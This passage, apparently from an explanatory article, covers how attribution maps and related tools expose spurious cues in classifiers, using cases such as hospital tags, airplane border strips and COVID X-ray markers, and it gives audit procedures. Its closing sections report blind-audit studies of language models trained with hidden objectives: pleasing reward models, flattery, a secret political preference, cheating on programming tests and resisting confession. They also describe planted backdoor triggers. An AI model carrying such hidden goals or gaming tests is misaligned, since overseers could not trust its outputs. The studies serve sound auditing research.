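The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If three heatmaps mark a corner, three mark a horse, and links connect only heatmaps within the same trio, two eigenvalues are zero. Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

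SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images into four groups. The heatmaps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The remaining two groups marked the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The paper describes this summary as needing no human interaction, but a person still had to work out what each group had in common.

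A reviewer can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by how clearly each class's Fisher vector heatmaps split into groups. Horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. The boat classifier mostly recognized water. But the researchers had already found both faults by reading heatmaps, so this tested SpRAy on known cues.

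SpRAy also found a cue in airplane photographs that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For an airplane in the sky, this usually adds plain blue strips. SpRAy isolated a small group of heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image, where these strips had been added.

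They then tested the cue by filling out the images in other ways. For airplane images, every alternative lowered the average airplane score, and random noise lowered it most. Unfamiliar borders disturbing the network could explain these drops, but that doesn't easily explain why plain sky-blue strips *raised* the airplane score of images without airplanes. The effect was also larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the heatmaps.

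This is probably the best published evidence that attribution can expose an unknown cue. Looking through the original photographs would not have revealed the strips, because the researchers' software added them later. However, the cue seems to have been minor, since the network still recognized airplanes mainly by the airplane itself.

SpRAy has since become easier to use. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents tools that compute the heatmaps, group them and display the groups in a web application. The user still explores the groups and decides which look suspicious.

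### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In the most prominent medical case, researchers suspected a spurious cue before they produced attribution maps. In 2020, many papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training data often came from two unrelated sources. In their own dataset of this kind, 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

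The researchers trained networks on this dataset and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The loss was no smaller with simpler models, or when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the researchers decided to pinpoint the shortcuts after seeing such drops.

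The external test had shown that something was wrong but not what it was, and the attribution maps suggested possible causes. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. Other highlighted features included the image edges, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

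DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed how the lungs looked, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably switched their predictions on the transformed images. Because several features changed together, these switches don't show which features mattered.

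Editing one feature at a time was more informative. When the researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the markers. The change was significantly larger than from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, which imitated a difference in patient positioning, also raised the predicted odds.

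So the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but these edits don't show how much of the lost performance each cue accounts for. An arrow or image edge that the maps highlighted is only a candidate cue until someone tests it too.

External tests can miss shortcuts that work in both the original and the external dataset. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that uses sex as a cue will look accurate in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared in external tests, and how much of the rest came from shortcuts is a guess.

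Attribution helped identify which cues to test in this case. The case is weaker evidence that attribution maps would have alerted someone who had no doubts about the data.

### From heatmaps to internal features

SpRAy, which groups heatmaps, works only for cues that stay in a well-defined place, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. It doesn't work for cues that affect the whole image, such as a slight color shift from a particular scanner. The Reveal2Revise framework therefore also looks for unusual features inside the model. Its four steps are to reveal a possible bias, build a representation of it, revise the model and evaluate it again. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extended the first two steps.

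The process starts with images or internal features that look like outliers, which experts inspect. If they agree that a few images share an artifact, a concept activation vector $h_l$ represents it as a direction in layer $l$ of the network, as in TCAV. Every other image $x$ then gets a bias score

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h_l^\top a_l(x),$$

where $a_l(x)$ is the network's internal activity in that layer. Annotators check the images with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the software computes a better direction from them. For an artifact that has a location, LRP can then explain the bias score itself and mark the artifact's pixels.

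This can save a lot of labeling. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skin photographs contain a ruler. An annotator who checks 200 random photographs would expect to find two rulers. If the photographs were perfectly ranked, the first 100 would all contain one. But someone still has to recognize that the first few rulers are a problem.

Pahde and colleagues applied the framework to skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They report both planted and naturally occurring artifacts across all four datasets, with models that included vision transformers. Some of their main examples, such as band-aids and rulers next to skin lesions, were already known to researchers. The paper is therefore better evidence that the framework can collect and remove a cue than that it finds unknown cues.

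Some methods find internal features without labels and, unlike TCAV, without anyone having to propose a concept first. One approach breaks the network's activity into recurring directions. Another uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe the activity with a few active features at a time. Someone still has to inspect the directions and work out which represent artifacts. Pahde and colleagues caution that factorization methods don't guarantee that any direction will correspond to a given artifact.

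### Cues that arrive with a name

Naming a feature is itself hard, and two recent methods produce words directly. Neither uses attribution maps.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE. The method relies on models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a fire truck lies close to the words "fire truck". BEE trains a linear classifier on the image vectors. The weights for each class start as the vector for the class name and shift during training toward whatever else helps predict the class.

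To find out what they drifted toward, BEE collects phrases from automatically generated captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary database remove phrases related to the classes. For class $k$ with trained weights $w_k^*$, each remaining phrase $c_i$ gets the score

$$s_{k,i}^{+} = w_k^{*\top} M(c_i) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*\top} M(c_i),$$

where $M(c_i)$ is the phrase's vector. If "firemen" scores 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 with its least similar class, the result is 0.25. If "outdoors" scores 0.30 and 0.28, the result is 0.02, because that phrase fits every class about equally well. BEE keeps the phrases at the top of each list, with an automatic cutoff.

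On ImageNet, most of the cues it listed were previously unreported. The researchers tested some of them on generated pictures, 1,000 for each description. A CLIP model adapted to ImageNet recognized the peafowl in 100% of ordinary peafowl pictures, but in 5.3% when the description also asked for firemen. The model labeled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck". It recognized a Mexican hairless dog in 47.5% of pictures, but in 0.9% when the description added a man reading a newspaper, and it labeled 36.6% of the pictures with the man "crossword".

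These results are striking, but an image generator could easily draw a fire truck behind firemen or a crossword in a newspaper. The paper says the pictures don't show these things, though editing a photograph would be a cleaner test. The headline accuracy loss of up to 95% comes from the peafowl, so it is weak evidence of the loss for a typical entry on the lists.

BEE needs almost no human labeling, and it can find a cue even if the data contain no example where the cue misleads the model. But it can't find a cue that the captions leave out, and software that describes everyday scenes may never mention a hospital tag or a blurred background. An auditor would also have to check which phrases the language model initially classifies as irrelevant to the task.

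*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires even less access, because the auditor needs to see only a classifier's output probabilities. The method starts with a short description, generates an image from it and records the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen class. One language model suggests how to improve the description, and another rewrites it. UNBOX repeats these steps and collects the words that occur in high-scoring descriptions.

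The researchers tested whether these words could expose cues in Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, and in CelebA, where gender predicts blond hair. They report results competitive with methods that need a model's internals or its training data. Both cues are standard benchmarks, so they again recovered known cues. A person must also decide which words are suspicious, because "feathers" and "lake" may both raise the probability of "waterbird".

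UNBOX would appeal to the engineer with the knee X-rays because it needs no training data. But the hospital's tag could appear on the list only if the image generator produced convincing knee X-rays and at some point added something like the tag to them.

### How the methods do under the same conditions

Developers of these methods usually choose their own datasets and comparisons, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a model under the same difficult conditions. Data was scarce, and the cue almost always appeared with its class, including in the validation data used to choose settings. The datasets were partly synthetic and partly real.

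Four of the five correction methods need to know which images contain the cue, and studies usually assume that this information exists. Delzer and Bender tested these four methods with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy's groups, which makes their study a rare independent check on SpRAy.

SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when the cue and class occurred together in all but a very few images. The second problem comes from how SpRAy groups images. Suppose 495 of 500 horse images have a tag and five don't. With $k = \log 500$, or about 6, SpRAy links each untagged image to six others. Only four of those can be untagged, so at least two must be tagged, and the untagged images can't form a separate group.

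This failure may not be so serious for discovery, because a reviewer can still see a tag if nearly every heatmap in the only group marks it. Drawing someone's attention to the cue is easier than sorting each image correctly. Complex features are more worrying, because a reviewer might not recognize them even in a clean group.

Methods based on explanations generally corrected models better than the alternatives. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images and doesn't need cue labels. Bender also helped to develop this method, so another group should repeat the comparison. The experimenters knew every cue in advance, so the ranking only reflects how well the methods correct a model for a known cue.

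### The cues that nobody found

Published discoveries show that attribution can find an unknown cue, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 teams inspect their models with heatmaps, and ten find a cue and publish it. The literature would contain the same ten papers whether the other 90 models had no spurious cue or each had one that its team missed. Teams also have little reason to publish a suspicious heatmap that turned out to be a false alarm.

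The airplane strips are unusual because there is a record of the researchers missing the cue. They overlooked it in the heatmaps and found it only because they searched again with SpRAy. Most teams don't search twice, and a second search with a similar method would probably overlook many of the same cues.

The discoveries are also probably not typical of the cues that exist. Copyright tags, border strips and laterality markers all appear in a specific place that a heatmap can mark, and two of the three are text. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions other kinds of cues, including medical models that depended on image quality and a model of sheet metal manufacturing that judged products by the speed of production instead of the forces on the metal. A heatmap has no obvious way to show image quality, so a team that relied on heatmaps could miss such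 a cue and have nothing to report.

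## What attribution can establish in a model audit

The engineer with the knee X-rays could end her audit by claiming that the network uses the hospital tag, that it doesn't use the tag, or that it uses no spurious cue at all. Attribution maps provide different evidence about each claim.

To show that a network uses a spurious cue such as a tag, an investigator has to add, remove or alter the tag and see whether the predictions change. An attribution map can give her the idea of testing the tag, which may well be the hardest part. But the map provides little evidence that the network uses the tag, since maps often highlight tags that a network ignores.

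### Why a dark tag doesn't clear the model

If the attribution map doesn't highlight the tag, the investigator might conclude that the network doesn't use it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, et al., 2022) analyzes this inference for methods with two properties, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. For reasonably flexible models, using these scores to judge whether the output is sensitive to a feature can be no better than guessing.

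For example, suppose the tag's brightness $t$ adds $g(t) = 4t(1-t)$ to the output. With a black baseline, a fully bright tag gets a score of $g(1) - g(0) = 0$. But dimming the tag slightly, to $t = 0.9$, raises the output by 0.36.

The theorem is about the worst case. Real networks may behave better, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend querying the model many times instead of relying on attribution. If the engineer adds the tag to 300 random untagged X-rays and no prediction changes, she can be 95% confident that the tag would change fewer than 1% of predictions on such X-rays. She should also vary the tag's brightness, because in the example above a fully bright tag has the same effect as no tag.

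Redundant cues can also mislead the investigator. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. She notes that deleting one word at a time misses redundant features. If two warning signs in a patient's notes are each enough to make a model call for immediate care, deleting either one has little effect because the other is still sufficient. If every tagged X-ray also has a stripe that predicts the same diagnosis, removing the tag may not change the model's prediction. Adding the tag to X-rays with neither the tag nor the stripe would reveal its effect.

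### Why unremarkable maps don't show that a model is sound

The claim that the network uses no spurious cue covers every possible cue, including those nobody has thought of. Fifty maps that all highlight the knee joint can't support it, because the cue may not be present in any of the fifty inputs, or the method may fail to mark it. Even an accurate map can fail to reveal a spurious cue. If one hospital's scanner makes bones slightly brighter, and that hospital treats more arthritis, the network could use the brightness of the joint, and an accurate map would still highlight the joint.

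If a fraction $p$ of inputs contains a cue, the probability that $n$ random maps include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a cue in 1% of inputs, 50 maps give a probability of about 39%, and it takes 299 maps to reach 95%.

An engineer reviewing attribution maps discovers a spurious cue only if the input contains it, the map marks it, and she recognizes it as suspicious. Suppose 1% of inputs contain the cue, the map marks it in half of those, and she recognizes a marked cue one time in five. Then one random map in a thousand leads to a discovery. She has a 5% chance of discovering the cue in 50 maps and needs 2,995 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that each map gives her an independent chance. If the method never marks blur, or it never occurs to her that highlighted bones could mean age, more maps won't help.

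So a clean result should barely change her mind. Say she starts with a 30% probability that the network uses a cue of this kind. If 50 maps had a 5% chance of exposing it and she finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7} \approx 0.29.$$

### Choosing which maps to inspect

The investigator can improve her chances by choosing the inputs more carefully. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 10,000 X-rays contain the cue and she is limited to 50 maps.

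| How she picks the 50 inputs | Where the cue is | Chance of at least one cue-bearing input |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Anywhere | 39% |
| 5 from each of ten equal classes | In 10% of one class | 41% |
| 10 from each of five hospitals | In half of the 200 X-rays from the smallest hospital | 99.9% |
| 50 errors | In 20% of errors | Over 99.9% |
| 50 errors | In 0.1% of errors | 5% |

Sampling by class hardly helps here, because only five of the maps come from the affected class. For a 95% chance she would need 29 maps from each class, or 290 in total, almost as many as with random sampling. Sampling by hospital helps a lot, because the smallest hospital supplies only 2% of the X-rays but 20% of the sample.

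Whether errors are worth sampling depends on the data. In the hospital's own X-rays, the tag usually leads the network to the right answer, so tagged images will be rare among the errors. They should be more common in data where the tag no longer correlates with arthritis. A network that relies on the tag can also miss arthritis because the tag is absent, and then the map has no tag to mark. She should therefore look at confident, correct predictions as well.

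No sampling scheme helps if the data doesn't contain the cue. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to all tools that explain a model's behavior on a dataset. The researchers planted some triggers in 1 of every 3,000 training images, so an auditor would need to view maps for about 9,000 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one of these triggers. When they gave 16 attribution methods images that did contain a trigger, most struggled to beat an edge detector. They had more success with tools that synthesize images that push the network toward a chosen class, though these also left much room for improvement.

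### From a few explanations to a claim about the model

Suppose the engineer does see the tag marked in three maps. She may be tempted to say that the network "looks at the tag", which is a claim about thousands of X-rays she hasn't inspected. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, offer a way to check such generalizations. The auditor writes a rule that states which features it applies to and what range their attribution scores should fall in. For a random feature $U$ with score $e(U)$, let $a(U) = 1$ if the rule applies, and let $b(U)$ be the predicted range. The rule then has a coverage $\kappa$ and a validity $\nu$:

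$$\kappa = P\bigl(a(U) = 1\bigr), \qquad \nu = P\bigl(e(U) \in b(U) \mid a(U) = 1\bigr).$$

Coverage is how often the rule applies, and validity is how often it is right when it does. Sharpness is high if few scores overall fall in the predicted range, so a rule that is right only because its range includes almost every score has low sharpness.

In one example, a classifier of movie reviews gives the word "memorable" a SHAP score of 0.48. A reader might infer that words at least as positive as "memorable" score at least as high. That rule covers 1.6% of the words and is right 3.1% of the time. Making it right 90% of the time requires widening the range to −0.01 to 1, which tells a reader little more than that positive words rarely count against a review. A reader might also assume that words like "the" and "of" hardly matter, but their scores are within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time.

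Reading more explanations doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah simulated several ways an auditor might generalize from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With 10, only one approach produced a rule that was right more than 80% of the time. They also wrote nine rules themselves, which took about three hours. These rules cover every word and are right about 90% of the time, but they predict ranges so wide that they would be right about 75% of the time by chance.

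For the X-rays, the rule could be that the tag's average score is among the top 10% of scores in the image. If this holds in 480 of 500 tagged X-rays, the rule's validity is 96%. But the rule describes the maps, and the network's predictions may still not depend on the tag. Clark and colleagues' networks, whose maps marked a watermark that was absent from the training data, might have passed a similar check. The engineer also has to think of the tag before she can write the rule, so *ExSum* is more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding a new one.

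### A procedure for the audit

The evidence suggests the following order of work:

1. **Rehearse with planted cues.** Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before they analyze the actual model. They should train models that are guaranteed to use known features, and check that the planned method highlights them. The rehearsal should include several kinds of cue, such as a tag, a blurred background, a color shift and two marks that matter only together.
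2. **Include clean models.** The reviewers shouldn't know which models are clean. How often they report a cue in a clean model shows how much their later suspicions are worth.
3. **Sample the inputs.** The auditor draws from every data source and class, and from both errors and correct predictions. She records how many inputs she inspected from each.
4. **Explain the right class.** At first she has to use the predicted class. Once she suspects a cue, she should follow the guidance from Adebayo and colleagues, which is to use inputs that contain the cue and explain the class it is aligned with.
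5. **Turn each suspicion into a hypothesis.** "The tag looks important" is too vague to fail. "Adding the tag to an untagged X-ray will change at least 10% of negative predictions to positive" could turn out to be false.
6. **Test the hypothesis.** She edits the inputs or uses data in which the cue is uninformative, for instance with the tag on half of the healthy knees and half of the arthritic ones.
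7. **Report the search along with the result.** If she finds nothing, she can report how many maps she inspected and what share of each kind of planted cue the reviewers caught in rehearsal.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why the clean models matter. The study looks for hidden trigger words by measuring how much fine-tuning (further training on new data) changed a language model's response to each token. The raw measurements didn't reveal the trigger, which stood out only when the researchers compared each token's value with its values in a few clean fine-tuned models.

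An edit also needs a control, because any change to an input can disturb a model. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage audit. The first stage uses word statistics to find parts of the data that predict the label. The second removes the suspect values, such as version strings, and separately removes another recurring kind of value as a control. If performance drops sharply without the suspect values but not without the control values, that is evidence that the model relies on the suspect values. For the X-rays, the control could be a patch of the same size over another corner.

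An auditor can also miss unknown cues if she keeps only the attribution results that match what she already suspects. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) uses SHAP to find words that have too much influence on predictions of when patients will leave the hospital. It flags a word only if it has a high score and matches a predefined list of terms related to discharge, such as "home" and "tomorrow". This may be a sensible way to remove a known problem, but it would ignore a doctor's name or a formatting code no matter how high its score.

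### Blind audits of language models

Auditors in a blind audit don't know what the experimenters planted in the model, so their situation is close to the engineer's. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found this objective. The teams had several tools, including a sparse autoencoder, which reads a model's internal activity instead of scoring its input. Their success therefore can't be credited to any single tool.

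Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit with different tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It generated varied text openings for the model to complete and used no information from inside the model.

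Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped with only some models. For models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. In some failed audits, the tool had returned relevant evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Similarly, an investigator can look at a correct heatmap and not realize what it means.

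Neither study tested input attribution, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten named fields. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one explanation tool. It then had to infer the rule, which a second AI system used to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The results below are for models that were not trained to explain themselves. Field F1 measures how well the fields in the inferred rule match those in the true rule, where 100% is a perfect match.

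| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | Accuracy on new inputs | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, another attribution method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens, which reads intermediate predictions | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

This is probably the best evidence that input attribution helps an auditor who doesn't know the target. Attribution improved the auditor's choice of fields much more than the predictions, because predicting also required working out the exact thresholds in the rule. Zhong and colleagues found that attribution scores depended largely on whether a field was part of the rule, while the logit lens mostly reflected which field it was, whether or not the model used it.

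However, the test leaves out much of what makes unknown cues hard to find. All ten fields appear in every input, so the auditor can't miss one through bad sampling. Each field is named, so the auditor doesn't have to work out what a highlighted patch represents. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether a field is spurious.

The success rates also depend on how the experimenters planted the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three habits, such as a preference for Italian food. The resulting models showed each habit about equally often, but tools that read internal activity found it much more easily in some models than in others. Models that learned the habit during a normal stage of training were often harder to audit than models that learned it in a separate stage afterward. The study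 didn't test input attribution, but its results are a good reason to plant rehearsal cues in the original training data, where a hospital tag would be.

### Cheap hypotheses and false leads

The strongest case for attribution is that it is a quick way to get ideas to test. On the models that Delaunay studied, an explanation based on 512 altered versions of an input took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the 299 maps from the sampling calculation would take at most 16 minutes. Rauba (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, uses illustrative examples to make a similar case for quick visual exploration of which tokens a language model is sensitive to. If investigators properly test every suspicion, a wrong map wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

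The objection is that this time could have gone into a better search. Maps tend to favor conspicuous features, so the auditor may keep checking tags and edges while the network uses something less visible. In *AuditBench*, an agent used a tool meant to make models more honest, but the tool often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. The agent pursued them, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A misleading heatmap could waste an auditor's effort in the same way, although the tool in *AuditBench* wasn't an attribution method.

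To settle this, researchers would have to compare auditors who have maps with auditors who spend the same time without them. *Pando* comes closest, and attribution helped its auditors, but they were AI systems with no time limit to divide between reading explanations and testing ideas. For images, the engineer could at least look through the raw X-rays before she opens any maps, so that the maps don't determine what she notices first.

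Direct tests are also getting cheaper. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behavior in a language model's answers, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The agent suspected the parameter names "max" and "min", and when it renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

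Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read internal activity helped another AI agent predict the effects of such edits. The agent did no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but almost never that one caused the other. An attribution map is at least meant to connect the input to the output.

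But this system starts from answers that look wrong or strange, and a network that relies on a hospital tag may give only correct, ordinary answers on that hospital's X-rays. Investigators would then have no reason to examine its predictions, but an attribution map of a correct diagnosis might still highlight the tag.
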